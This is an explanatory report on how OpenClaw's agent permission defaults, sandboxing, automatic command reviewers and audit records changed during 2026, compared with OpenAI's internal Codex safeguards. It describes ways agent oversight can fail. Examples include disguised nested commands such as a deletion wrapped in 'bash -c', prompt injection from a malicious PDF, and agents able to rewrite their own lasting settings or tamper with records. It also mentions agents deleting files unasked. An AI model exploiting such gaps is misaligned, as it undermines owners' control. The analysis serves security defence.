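The comments under the Reddit posts contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer. Limiting the agent's access was the most common, at 27%, followed by isolation at 17% and monitoring at 14%. Human approval accounted for 10%. Akhond and colleagues conclude that users often make up for weak or missing safeguards, and that developers should build these controls into the defaults. OpenClaw's documentation supports this conclusion for isolation, because owners had to turn the sandbox on themselves. The support is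 less clear for exposed gateways, which one Reddit poster blamed on users' misconfigurations.

The study cannot separate the defaults of early February from later ones, because its posts run until July and the published figures are not broken down by version. Akhond and colleagues treat the posts and issues as reports, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. For instance, one Reddit user complained that OpenClaw had no audit logging, although the program did save session transcripts.

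IMDA reached a similar view in its May guidance, which drew on the experience of Singaporean government agencies and companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. IMDA calls OpenClaw's configurations "permissive by default" and notes that without a sandbox the agent can open any file the user can, including those where OpenClaw stores passwords and access keys. IMDA thinks people may reasonably accept such risks for a more useful assistant, but should do so deliberately and not because they overlooked a default.

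The guidance recommends running OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud server, giving it its own accounts, and keeping logs and emergency stops where the agent cannot change them. It also recommends enforcing human approval through the system's controls, not just the prompt, and then testing that the approval works. IMDA's example is to ask the agent to "clean up the folder" and check that it pauses, shows a preview and waits for a person before deleting anything. Under OpenClaw's defaults in early February, no active setting would have made the agent wait.

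## OpenClaw's defaults after its creator joined OpenAI

In autumn 2026, an OpenClaw agent on an ordinary installation could still delete files on its owner's computer without asking, as it could before Steinberger joined OpenAI. By then the project had tightened its default rules for add-ons and paired devices, and its approval system was far better than in February. But owners had to turn that system on themselves, because in April the project had made running commands without prompts the official default.

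### Stricter plugins and looser commands

The first changes after Steinberger's move were cautious. On 24 February, SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* (2026) described steady security work in recent releases, including safer default settings.

Version 2026.3.31, from the end of March, went further. OpenClaw has a built-in scanner that looks for dangerous code in plugins, the add-ons that extend the agent. According to the release notes, installation now stops by default if the scanner reports a critical problem or if the scan itself fails. Otherwise, a plugin that crashed the scanner could get through. Some plugins that used to install without trouble might now need the option `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`. The rule also covers the extra software needed by some skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks.

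The same release restricted nodes, such as a paired phone or second computer. Pairing a node no longer made its commands available to the agent until the owner separately approved it. Tasks that started on a node also had access to fewer tools.

Version 2026.4.2 followed in early April and loosened the rules for commands. OpenClaw announced in the release notes that commands on the gateway's computer and on nodes would now "default to YOLO mode", the project's name for no-prompt mode. The policy for what could run became "full", and the prompt setting became "off". By May, OpenClaw was describing this in its documentation as "the default host behavior unless you tighten it explicitly". It also warned that no-prompt mode adds no separate check for commands written to disguise what they do.

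The release also changed the fallback for prompts that nobody can answer. It was "deny" in January but "full" in the May documentation, so if an owner turned prompts back on and overlooked the fallback, commands might have run whenever no approval app was available. By July, OpenClaw had reversed this part of the change and documented "deny" as the default fallback.

### The missing reason for the April change

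The April release note gives no reason for the new default. Unlike most of the surrounding entries, it also doesn't credit a contributor or give the number of a pull request, the page where developers propose and discuss a code change.

In a post on its security plans, OpenClaw explained why people use no-prompt mode. "Prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them," it wrote, and after a few minutes users turn them off so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* similarly reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. But OpenClaw's post does not mention the April decision, and it proposes fewer and better prompts rather than removing them entirely.

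The release notes suggest a more practical explanation. In February, an ordinary installation skipped the approval check because its location was still set to "sandbox" even though no sandbox existed. Version 2026.3.31 changed that setting to "auto", which selects the gateway's computer when there is no sandbox. The approvals policy for that computer may then have started to apply, and owners who had never seen a prompt would have started getting them. The no-prompt default arrived two days later, judging by the version numbers, and would have restored what those owners were used to. Version 2026.4.2 also fixed local commands that had been failing with pairing errors since 2026.3.31, so the developers were fixing problems from that release.

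No developer has confirmed this reconstruction. If it is right, the April change altered the documented policy more than it altered most owners' experience. It would have most affected people who had deliberately chosen to run commands on the gateway's computer and relied on the default policy there, because they would have stopped getting prompts.

### Automatic review

In spring 2026 the project offered an alternative to asking about everything or nothing. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes an optional setting, "auto", in which a second model reviews commands that the owner has not accepted in advance. A command on the host goes through these steps:

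1. The harness compares the command with the allowlist and with fixed rules for safe programs. If it matches, it runs.
2. If it doesn't match, the harness sends a reviewing model the command and its arguments, the folder, the machine, the names of any environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts) and an analysis of the command's structure.
3. The reviewing model may allow the command to run once, and only if it judges the risk to be low.
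4. A person decides if the model is unsure, sees a higher risk, takes too long or is unavailable. The same happens if OpenClaw cannot work out the command's structure, or if text inside the command tries to give the reviewer instructions.
5. If nobody can answer, the machine's fallback setting applies.

The design follows a reviewer that OpenAI had already built into Codex. OpenClaw's version uses the same model as the agent unless the owner chooses another, so it may share the agent's blind spots. The project suggests that someone who runs a small model at home could pay for a stronger one just to review the agent's proposals.

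The published list of what the reviewer receives also doesn't include the user's request, so the reviewer can judge whether a command looks dangerous but not whether anyone wanted it. The project's post on its security plans describes the user's question, "did I want this to happen?", as the harder problem. It says the developers are experimenting with approvals that take the task into account.

The project wrote in its announcement, "We are not changing the default today." It would consider making automatic review the default for more users if it proved useful, but it wanted to protect people "without taking away operator choice". It recommended no-prompt mode only where the owner already trusts the environment or has isolated it by other means. No-prompt mode was nevertheless the default on ordinary laptops, which do not fit that description.

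In July, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* documentation had a heading "Recommended default", under which it advised using "auto" for coding agents. A reader in a hurry might wrongly conclude that a new installation already worked that way.

In version 2026.8.1, the developers changed automatic review to send more cases to a person, including shell commands whose contents OpenClaw could not inspect. By October, the automatic reviewer could also refuse a command. It then gives the agent the reason, and the agent must find a safer method or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, the case goes to a person. Because a refusal produces no approval request, it spares owners some interruptions, but they may not learn at the time that the agent tried something dangerous.

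### The four modes of OpenClaw 2.0

Version 2026.8.1, also called OpenClaw 2.0, came out at the end of August. It gave each session, meaning each continuing conversation with an agent, a choice of four permission modes. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* sets them out in its August edition:

| Mode | Files | Commands not on the allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The agent can read files in the session's folder | Refused, like all other commands |
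| Guarded | The agent can read and change files in the session's folder | A person decides |
| Workspace | The agent can read and change files in the session's folder | A reviewing model decides or asks a person |
| Full access | No limit | They run without a prompt |

The modes combine choices that owners previously had to make in several places. Guarded mode limits both commands and file edits, which have separate settings in OpenClaw. Before the modes existed, an owner who required approval for commands might still have had an agent that could edit files anywhere.

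The harness, not the model, enforces these limits. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, an agent in a read-only session has no tools for editing or writing files. Compaction cannot remove this limit the way it removed the instruction Yue had typed into the chat. The exception is when people run another company's harness, such as Codex, inside OpenClaw, because that harness may keep its own tools and apply its own rules.

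Only administrators can choose full access. A per-message setting can tighten a session's mode but not loosen it, and scheduled work keeps the policy it was created under.

The release also gave each approval request one lasting record, which the owner's browser and phone share, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*. The first valid answer settles the request, and stopping a task cancels its pending approvals. If an owner permanently approves a recurring job, OpenClaw shows the exact command and how often the job has used the permission, and the owner can withdraw the approval before the next run.

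OpenClaw also ties each approval to the exact request, command, session and person that received it, so it should not carry over to someone else's request. This would not have helped Ash, the agent in *Agents of Chaos* that asked the wrong person before resetting its email account, because Ash just asked in the chat. OpenClaw's new approval records help only when a setting makes the harness request approval, and none of the default settings for commands does that.

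### What a new session gets

A new session inherits the general settings for the installation or the agent unless someone selects guarded mode or one of the other three modes. In the October edition of its documentation, OpenClaw describes what happens if the owner has changed nothing: "Without those settings or sandboxing, the default is full access."

Sandboxing was also still off by default. According to the release notes for version 2026.8.1, "Direct execution remains the default", and TechSpot reported the same. As in February, neither prompts nor isolation protected a new owner's files unless the owner turned them on. Full access had been a side effect of how several settings combined, but it was now a documented default.

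Older sessions without their own mode keep the installation's previous settings after an upgrade. An owner who selects guarded mode for a new conversation might therefore still have an old WhatsApp conversation in which the same agent has full access.

A user's test in the autumn is consistent with the documentation. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises the test, in which Parvez Mohammed ran version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini with a small local model. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its configured workspace and ran commands on the host. It refused to create one file elsewhere on the disk, but the refusal seems to have come from the model, since the harness allowed the other actions. OpenClaw's own security audit rated the missing sandbox as critical because the agent also had web access. The test does not prove the documented default, because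 the summary does not include whether Mohammed had changed any settings first.

According to the October documentation, full access also let an agent make lasting changes to OpenClaw's configuration without a prompt, even if the agent had that access by default. The mid-November edition adds that a model cannot approve an increase in its own permissions. An owner can require a person's approval for all lasting configuration changes by setting `autoApproveChanges` to false.

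By November, owners could also choose a default mode for new sessions they start themselves. This default does not apply to existing sessions or to work the agent does on its own schedule. Someone who picks guarded mode this way would still need to check the general settings, because nobody is watching the agent during scheduled work.

Two smaller defaults became looser in the same period:

- Version 2026.9.2, in September, let agents on a shared gateway read and search one another's conversations if the owner had not restricted this. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* warns that this includes other users' transcripts, and tells administrators to review their settings before upgrading.
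- In October, the tool that applies patches to files stayed inside the agent's workspace by default, even when commands had full access. By mid-November it could change files elsewhere, which the documentation presents as consistent with the other file tools.

Version 2026.11.3, released on 10 November, did not change the defaults for running commands. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists it as a collection of fixes with no new features or configuration options. In late November, the documentation still listed the host's default as allowing commands to run without matching an allowlist.

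### One deletion under different settings

Suppose that an agent is tidying a downloads folder and proposes the command `rm ~/Downloads/old-installer.dmg`, which permanently deletes one file. The owner has no sandbox and has never added this command to the allowlist. What happens next depends on the settings:

| Setting | What happens to the command | If nobody can answer a prompt |
|---|---|---|
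| January policy for the gateway's computer, if the owner had selected that location | The owner gets a prompt | OpenClaw refuses the command |
| Ordinary installation in January | It runs | No prompt appears |
| Default from version 2026.4.2 | It runs | No prompt appears |
| Automatic review | It runs once if the reviewing model considers it low-risk; otherwise the owner normally gets a prompt | The fallback applies |
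| Guarded mode | The owner gets a prompt | The fallback applies |

In OpenClaw's current documentation, the fallback is "deny". If an owner turned on automatic review in the spring, when the fallback was still "full", the deletion might have gone ahead without anyone answering.

Guarded mode handles this command almost exactly as the January policy was supposed to. Its main improvement is that it works as soon as the owner selects it, whereas the January policy had no effect until the owner also changed where commands ran.

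Automatic review is harder to predict. A model might reasonably classify one old installer in a downloads folder as unimportant. But it would receive the same information whether the agent was following the owner's request to tidy the folder or an instruction in a malicious PDF to delete that file. The command also would not show whether the installer was the owner's only copy of some discontinued software.

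An agent can also put one command inside another, as in `bash -c "rm ~/Downloads/old-installer.dmg"`. A harness that checks only the first word finds `bash`, which the owner may already have accepted, and misses the deletion. OpenClaw's approval system now also checks the inner command, at least for the common forms, and highlights it in the prompt. This makes no difference under the April default, "full", which accepts every command.

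The developers have also changed what the owner's answer covers. "Allow once" covers that exact command. "Allow always" adds a lasting entry to the allowlist, which could be dangerous if it covered every future use of `rm`. In version 2026.8.1, they tied reusable approvals to the exact arguments and the working folder, so permission to delete one installer should not extend to other files.

### Metrics, audit records and secrets

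OpenClaw's record-keeping improved more steadily than its approval defaults. In February it had session transcripts but no dependable audit log.

OpenClaw added metrics first. By the end of April, it could send measurements of its activity to OpenTelemetry and Prometheus, two widely used open-source monitoring systems, so a company could watch many agents from one place. A test version in May added figures on which skills and tools the agents used, without including file paths or session identifiers. Version 2026.8.1 separately introduced anonymous usage statistics for the project's own use, which owners have to turn on.

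The same version added an audit history. It records decisions about tool use and actions in a session, as well as how approval requests ended, and lets an administrator look up whose identity was behind a particular run. The message history contains only metadata, such as when a message was sent, and not the text. Help Net Security journalist Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that conversations in the optional incognito mode skip the normal transcript but still leave audit metadata.

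This history is much more useful than the February logs to an owner trying to find out what happened to a missing file. But under the default settings nobody approves a command, so the record can show the action but no approver. The release also moved sessions and transcripts from loose files into a database, though an agent with full access could presumably still tamper with it because it is on the same computer.

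OpenClaw already redacted sensitive information by default in February, and later releases extended this to more places. In May, it added detailed diagnostics for model connections, with sensitive parts of web addresses removed. Version 2026.8.1 extended redaction to common types of password and access key in diagnostics and error messages. The November release still had to fix cases in which passwords could appear when someone viewed the configuration or when a search service returned an error.

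OpenClaw's handling of secrets has changed the most. OpenClaw 2026.2.26, released less than two weeks after Steinberger announced his move to OpenAI, introduced commands that find passwords in the configuration and replace them with references to an outside store. Version 2026.8.1 added OpenClaw's own store, which holds protected and agent-readable values. The model never receives a protected value; OpenClaw inserts it into an approved web request as the request goes out. OpenClaw passes agent-readable values to the commands the agent runs, which can print them or send them anywhere.

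OpenClaw does not encrypt this store on disk. It relies on file permissions to keep other people out, but those permissions do little against an agent that runs under its owner's account. Protected values stay out of the model's text in normal use, though an agent that can run any command might still be able to open the file that holds them. The insertion method covers only encrypted web requests from the gateway's computer and not, for example, commands in containers or on other devices.

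### Criticism, advisories and the cost of hardening

The unencrypted store and the missing sandbox were the main complaints about version 2.0. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) summarises an article of the same title in The Register, a technology news site. It describes a release that focused on ease of use, with a simpler installation and a browser app resembling ChatGPT, while the most important protections were weak or off. OpenClaw's release notes confirm both problems.

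The release improves security in several ways, so "dumpster fire" is too harsh a description of the whole. Pogorelec reports that the new setup stops an installation that would put OpenClaw on a network without authentication, which should prevent some exposures like those that Censys and Hunt.io found early in the year. The four modes, the approval records and the treatment of protected secrets also help owners who use them. But easier installation attracts people who know less about permissions and are the least likely to change a default, so the criticism of the defaults is more serious than it would have been in February, when most owners were enthusiasts.

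In the spring, Steinberger had answered the general charge that OpenClaw was insecure with figures on security advisories, which are formal reports of vulnerabilities. According to the post on OpenClaw's site, the project received 1,309 of them between 10 January and 30 April. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid; the other 28 were presumably still unsettled. Of the 109 reports marked critical, it published 14 and rejected 95. New reports had also become much less frequent.

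These numbers show that the project was fixing many real bugs and also handling many poor reports. They are weak evidence about its defaults, because its security policy treats some behaviour as expected and maintainers reject reports of it. One of Steinberger's examples of a worthless report is the claim that attackers can run code remotely because the agent runs commands. By this standard, an agent that deletes files without asking for confirmation is working as designed. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it means the project could fix every valid advisory without changing the effective default.

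Steinberger also wrote that ordinary users had lost features because of hardening. The project had tightened allowlists and accepted that some things would stop working for people with a single computer, although most of the changes addressed threats that arise when several people share an agent. The project made these changes because companies that face those threats were now running OpenClaw in production.

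The release notes partly support this. Version 2026.3.31 blocked plugin installations that used to work and broke some local commands for a few days. But the project had already made no-prompt mode the default when the post came out, and that is about the largest convenience it could have given a person with one computer. The project mainly tightened who could connect to OpenClaw and what outsiders could add to it, while keeping it easy for the owner's agent to act on the owner's files.

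### The influence of companies, including OpenAI

Companies that use OpenClaw have had some influence on this pattern. Steinberger credits Atlassian, a workplace software company, and other "enterprise partners" with pushing for better deployment, audit records, identity controls and handling of secrets. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub helped through an open-source security fund, and NVIDIA and Tencent contributed engineers. Version 2026.8.1 included much of what the enterprise partners had asked for, although its release notes do not attribute individual changes to them.

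A company with its own administrators needs safe defaults less than a home user does. It needs controls it can set for all its staff and records it can inspect, and OpenClaw has added many of both. The announcement of automatic review follows the same reasoning, describing the setting as the best fit for enterprise environments and leaving the default unchanged for everyone else.

OpenAI gave OpenClaw access to models and to Codex Security, a tool that searches code for vulnerabilities. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex was the acknowledged template for OpenClaw's automatic review. OpenAI also arranged an outside audit through a programme for open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the programme begins each project in consultation with the maintainer.

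The security firm Trail of Bits carried out that audit, using Codex for part of the work. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity and none critical. In one recurring problem, a limit on an agent did not always carry over when a request passed through several steps. In another, OpenClaw sometimes checked one file or action and then used a different one. The project fixed every finding it could act on, and released the fixes in version 2026.8.1 and in a long-term release for cautious users. The audit is the clearest case of OpenAI's involvement making OpenClaw safer. The fixes made existing limits more reliable for owners who had set them, but did not change which limits applied by default.

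No similar evidence links OpenAI to the no-prompt default. The April release note does not mention the company in connection with the change, and the post about keeping the default gives the owner's freedom to choose as the reason. Steinberger worked for OpenAI throughout this period while also making OpenClaw's technical decisions, so outsiders cannot easily separate the two roles. But OpenClaw was already running commands without prompts on ordinary installations before he took the job, so his own preference as its maintainer is at least as likely to explain the default as any interest of his employer.

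## How OpenAI runs OpenClaw on its own systems

OpenAI runs OpenClaw for its own staff, with protections that a fresh installation lacks. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had full access to codebases and plugins. One of them, Androidclaw, answers its team in chat channels. An OpenAI engineer told Lin that if someone complains that "the streaming seems glitchy", Androidclaw can trace the fault, write a fix, publish it with video evidence and merge it into the code.

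"Full access" here refers to what the agents can reach, whereas in OpenClaw's full access mode it means that commands run on the host without a prompt. An agent can be allowed to change every codebase in a company and still work inside a sandbox, with a second model checking some of its actions.

OpenAI seems to have chosen roughly that arrangement. Its November 2026 developer post, *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, covers agents that keep running between requests. The post's summary lists five parts: trusted control-plane services, Codex sandboxing, auto-review, agent identity and observability. OpenAI documents the sandbox and the reviewer in detail for Codex, its coding agent, but its settings for OpenClaw agents may differ.

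### What the five parts do

Control-plane services manage agents and leave the agents' work to other machines or processes. OpenClaw is divided in a similar way. Its gateway holds the chat connections, passwords and policies, and commands can run elsewhere. In its documentation, OpenClaw criticises harnesses that keep everything in one process under one user account. Putting such a process in a virtual machine does not help much, because the passwords are in there with the agent. When the passwords and policies are kept separate from the agent, an agent compromised by a prompt injection cannot simply open the password file or rewrite its own rules.

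The sandbox limits which files the agent's commands can change and which network addresses they can reach. OpenAI's auto-review covers actions that need to go beyond those limits.

Agent identity means that an agent acts under its own identity instead of an employee's. The company can then give the agent less access than the employee has, withdraw that access without locking the employee out, and tell which of the two made a change. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Is Going Enterprise (RFC 27) + Redis Agent File System* (2026) describes one way to do this, in a proposal for OpenClaw Enterprise, a platform for managing many agents in one organisation. The proposal gives each agent an identity distinct from that of whoever deployed it, and each team or customer its own gateway. OpenAI's internal version may work differently.

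Observability means keeping enough records to work out what an agent did and why. *Bounded Execution Enables Frictionless Low-Risk Actions*, which summarises an OpenAI post about the company's own use of Codex, lists user prompts, approvals, tool use and network decisions among the recorded events. An ordinary computer log might show that a file changed, but not that somebody asked for the change. When a security alert goes off, an AI model reads these records and helps the security team tell expected behaviour from a real problem.

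Some of OpenAI's work on managing agents is now public. Lin writes that OpenClaw Enterprise began at OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and that Red Hat and NVIDIA have since helped develop it. OpenAI and Red Hat are testing it internally. Lin does not name the OpenAI team that started it, but it may have been Claw Labs, Steinberger's team there.

### Where Codex can write and what it can reach

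When Codex starts, it checks whether the current folder is under version control, meaning that a program such as Git keeps earlier versions of the files. If so, it recommends a setting called Auto, which lets it read files, edit them and run commands in that folder without asking, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (copy from May 2026). In Auto, Codex still asks before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network. For a folder without version control, it recommends read-only mode, in which it asks before making any edit.

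OpenAI does not explain the distinction, but it probably exists because earlier versions make it easier for people to recover from mistakes. Codex also makes the `.git` folder, where Git keeps those versions, read-only by default, so an agent that wrongly deletes a file cannot also erase the file's history. Codex protects the `.codex` and `.agents` folders inside a project in the same way, which makes it harder for an agent to change the settings it works under.

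The command in the previous section deletes one old installer from the downloads folder. If the user started Codex in a programming project, Codex asks before running the command, because the installer is outside the workspace. It also asks if the user started it in the downloads folder and accepted the read-only recommendation. But if the user chose Auto for that folder, Codex deletes the installer without asking, because the sandbox protects only files outside the workspace. A fresh OpenClaw installation would delete the installer without asking in all three cases.

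Commands that Codex runs have no network access by default. Codex can still search the web, but it uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces the risk of prompt injection but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. The `--yolo` option removes the sandbox and approval prompts and also switches search to live pages, so the agent is more exposed to prompt injection when its commands are unrestricted.

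Commands have no network access by default. If a user turns it on, outgoing connections are unrestricted unless the user also turns on a separate feature that limits them to chosen sites. That feature's list of allowed sites starts empty, so it blocks every outside destination until the user adds some.

Codex works in two stages on OpenAI's own servers. During setup, it can use the network and any passwords the task needs, for example to download software. OpenAI removes the passwords before the agent starts work, and the agent then runs offline by default. If the agent follows a malicious instruction in a project file, it has no setup passwords to steal and no ordinary way to send data out.

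Apps that connect Codex to other services are harder to limit because their actions happen outside the sandbox. Codex can ask before using an app's tool if the tool is labelled as having side effects, and it always asks if the tool is labelled as destructive. These checks depend on the tool's developer labelling it correctly.

In *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Bolin (2026) says that users control the file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows. He describes training and alignment as the foundation of OpenAI's approach to safe agents, and the sandbox as a further layer. Open Interpreter's developers had also relied on the model's training, but without a dependable sandbox as a backup.

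### How the reviewer handles a request to leave the sandbox

Codex's reviewer appeared in version 0.115.0 in March 2026. According to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026), it was then an optional experiment called Smart Approvals, which sent approval requests to a "guardian subagent". OpenAI released it as Auto-review in late April, and the public file with its rules is still in a folder named "guardian".

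*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI built Auto-review. Codex users previously chose between a default mode that often needed their approval and a full access mode that avoided interruptions by giving up oversight. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user.

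The reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, such as a blocked network connection or a change outside the workspace. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. For the rest, the reviewer looks for four kinds of harm: sending private data to untrusted places, searching for passwords, weakening security in a lasting way and causing serious irreversible damage. The outcome depends on how risky it judges the action to be:

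- A low-risk or medium-risk action can go ahead if the policy allows it.
- A high-risk action also needs enough authorisation from the user, and no rule in the policy may forbid it.
- The reviewer refuses every critical-risk action.

If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action does not run. After a refusal, the agent can look for a safer method. The user can also override the refusal, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer treats this as context and can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. A company can therefore set limits that hold even when an employee disagrees.

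OpenClaw's own optional reviewer is more cautious than Codex's in one respect, since it can approve only low-risk commands. Codex's reviewer has better information for some decisions because it takes into account what the user authorised, which OpenClaw's apparently cannot do. For example, if a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and a malicious PDF leads it to upload tax returns, Codex's reviewer has a reason to refuse the upload, which the user didn't request.

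Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops to wait for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Most actions run inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approves about 99% of the rest. These figures measure convenience better than safety, since a high approval rate could mean nearly all the requests were harmless or that the reviewer was too lenient. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on dangerous actions and was satisfied enough to use it internally.

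By design, the reviewer does not check every action. It would not examine a mistaken deletion inside the workspace, because the sandbox already permits deletions there. When Codex operates other apps on the computer, OpenAI still sends requests for access to those apps directly to the user rather than to the reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues call Auto-review "a safer default" for coding agents in the summary of their post, but according to the May documentation, users still had to turn it on. Otherwise, approval requests went to the users.

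### The settings OpenAI chose for its own staff

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives some of the settings that the company uses internally, and they are not simply stricter than the public ones.

OpenAI turns on Auto-review, so its employees see fewer prompts than someone who installs Codex and accepts the defaults. It also lets the agent write to the whole `~/development` folder, where a programmer may keep many projects, while the public default normally covers only the current one. At OpenAI, Codex can reach network destinations that the company expects it to need, and it requests approval for unfamiliar ones, while for public users, commands have no network access by default.

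OpenAI employees cannot run Codex without a sandbox, because the company's list of allowed modes contains only read-only access and writing within the workspace. Codex can download such rules from a company's account and enforce them even if a developer edits the settings on their own machine, according to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*. OpenAI also requires web searches to use the cached index.

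OpenAI gives its agents more freedom within limits that staff cannot remove. This suits a company whose programmers use agents all day, and the reasoning is similar to that behind OpenHands' first design.

### How controls pass from one product to another

An OpenClaw agent can use Codex as its harness. Codex then runs the agent's work and can apply its own checks, while OpenClaw still delivers messages, routes approval requests to the owner and reports failures. OpenAI's safeguards can therefore reach people who never chose to install a coding agent.

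According to OpenClaw's post about the integration, the Codex harness supports both "unchained local execution" and modes with reviewed approvals. OpenClaw's defaults keep unattended work practical, and owners have to opt in to the reviewed modes. Those who opt in can have approval requests sent to Auto-review where Codex supports it.

OpenClaw also gives the agent its own Codex folder and does not silently import the owner's personal Codex set-up. This stops one agent's data from leaking into another's, but it also means that restrictions the owner has set on Codex for programming may not apply when OpenClaw uses it.

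A loose setting can pass between products too. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, when OpenClaw is in no-prompt mode and starts Claude's command-line tool, it sets that tool to bypass its own permission prompts. Since no-prompt mode is OpenClaw's default, an owner could lose this second chance to stop a command without ever opening Claude's settings. OpenClaw has a practical reason to bypass the prompts, since a prompt in a program that nobody is watching would leave the agent waiting indefinitely. But an owner who chose Anthropic's model may have expected Anthropic's approval policy as well, and gets OpenClaw's instead.

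OpenAI now offers Codex's harness directly to outside developers. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a service, in public beta since September, in which OpenAI operates the harness and developers choose where the agent's tools run. They can use a sandbox with the same infrastructure as Codex and ChatGPT, a sandbox from another company, or their own machines. Developers who use their own machines have to provide the isolation themselves.

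OpenClaw Enterprise is similarly flexible. Organisations can replace its harness, model or sandbox with their own or another company's, so a given deployment may not have the protections that OpenAI uses. Lin described OpenClaw Enterprise in September as ready for internal trials, with version 1.0 due later in the year.

### OpenAI's arrangement and a fresh installation

A person who installs OpenClaw at home gets few of these protections. In one user's test, the interface of a fresh install of version 2026.9.3 displayed "Default (Full Access)", according to ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the user's account. This matches OpenClaw's documentation from the autumn.

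The entries below on network access, record contents and settings changes describe how OpenAI runs Codex, so the company's OpenClaw agents may work somewhat differently.

| | Inside OpenAI | Fresh OpenClaw installation, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Codebases and plugins | Any file the owner's account can open, and any service the owner connects |
| Control services | Trusted services manage the agents | The gateway runs on the same computer as the agent's commands |
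| Isolation | Codex's sandbox | None; the sandbox is off |
| Network access for commands | Expected destinations only; unfamiliar ones need approval | Whatever the computer can reach |
| Approval | Auto-review for actions that leave the sandbox | None; commands run without prompts or review |
| Identity | Part of the set-up, so that systems can tell agents apart from staff | Commands run under the owner's account |
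| Records | Prompts, approvals, tool use and network decisions, which a security team can review | Transcripts and an audit history on the owner's computer |
| Changes to the settings | Administrators set limits that staff cannot remove | The owner can change anything, and the agent can change lasting settings without a prompt |

OpenClaw's documentation describes the same separation between control and execution that OpenAI uses, but a fresh installation does not separate them. Its diagram shows the gateway separate from isolated execution, with a note that sandboxing is off by default. With sandboxing off, the agent's commands run on the gateway's computer, near the passwords and policies that the gateway is supposed to keep out of their reach.

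The gateway itself is better protected from outsiders, since it still accepts only local connections by default.

### How much of the difference a home user could close

Some of OpenAI's protections need an organisation to run them. A household has no security team to investigate alerts, and a detailed record is of limited use if nobody reads it. Separate control services need a second computer or a rented server, and someone to maintain it. OpenClaw Enterprise is free and can run on one machine for development, but it is meant for companies with IT departments. Lin says many of these companies currently ban agents like OpenClaw.

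Trust boundaries are also clearer in a company. OpenAI's administrators can set rules for its programmers because they are different people with different powers. At home, the owner is usually both the administrator and the user, so no one else can keep the sandbox on when the prompts become annoying. A company also has more reason to require the sandbox, because an agent that takes requests from a whole team can expose one employee's work to another's mistake, while a personal agent mostly endangers its owner's files and accounts.

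Isolation and review depend much less on an organization's size. Codex's sandbox runs on an ordinary laptop, and its code is public. OpenClaw already supports several kinds of sandbox, including Docker containers, and has its own automatic reviewer. Review costs extra because a second model has to read each request, but it needs no staff. OpenClaw could turn on either protection for new installations, and home users would not need to build anything like OpenAI's infrastructure.

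Adopting Codex's defaults would make OpenClaw somewhat less useful. Those defaults suit programming, but people install OpenClaw to read email, book things and look after folders that have no saved versions. The same limits would block much of that work or lead to repeated requests for approval. A list of expected network destinations, like OpenAI's, is also easier to write for a team with known tools than for someone who might ask an agent about anything.

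These objections apply more to the network limits than to isolation and review. An agent could keep its internet access and still work in a sandbox that contains only the folders its owner chooses to share. It could also send deletions outside those folders to a reviewer. Neither change would protect the owner's email account, but a fresh installation would no longer give the agent access to every file on the computer. Isolation and review are therefore missing more because of OpenClaw's choice of defaults than because of what home users lack.

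Staff and infrastructure do not guarantee good oversight. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI said it had since extended its monitoring of its most capable models to every evaluation and every training run that uses reinforcement learning.

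## Dots, OpenAI's personal agents for subscribers

People who install OpenClaw at home have to turn on its main protections themselves, but OpenAI's paying customers get several from the start. Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, run on OpenAI's computers, so a user's own files are much safer than on a computer with a fresh OpenClaw installation. OpenAI also designed dots to ask before making a payment. The user's email, shopping accounts and private data are still at risk, because a dot needs access to them to be of much use.

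### What OpenAI launched

OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September at DevDay, its yearly developer conference. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents", meaning they keep working between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer, and at launch dots used the GPT-6 Astra model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Kanchwala's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* (2026) reported that the first users were Pro and Business Premium subscribers, who could connect their dots to thousands of apps.

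CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting and writing software among the suggested jobs for dots. Altman compared handing work to a dot with delegating to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff".

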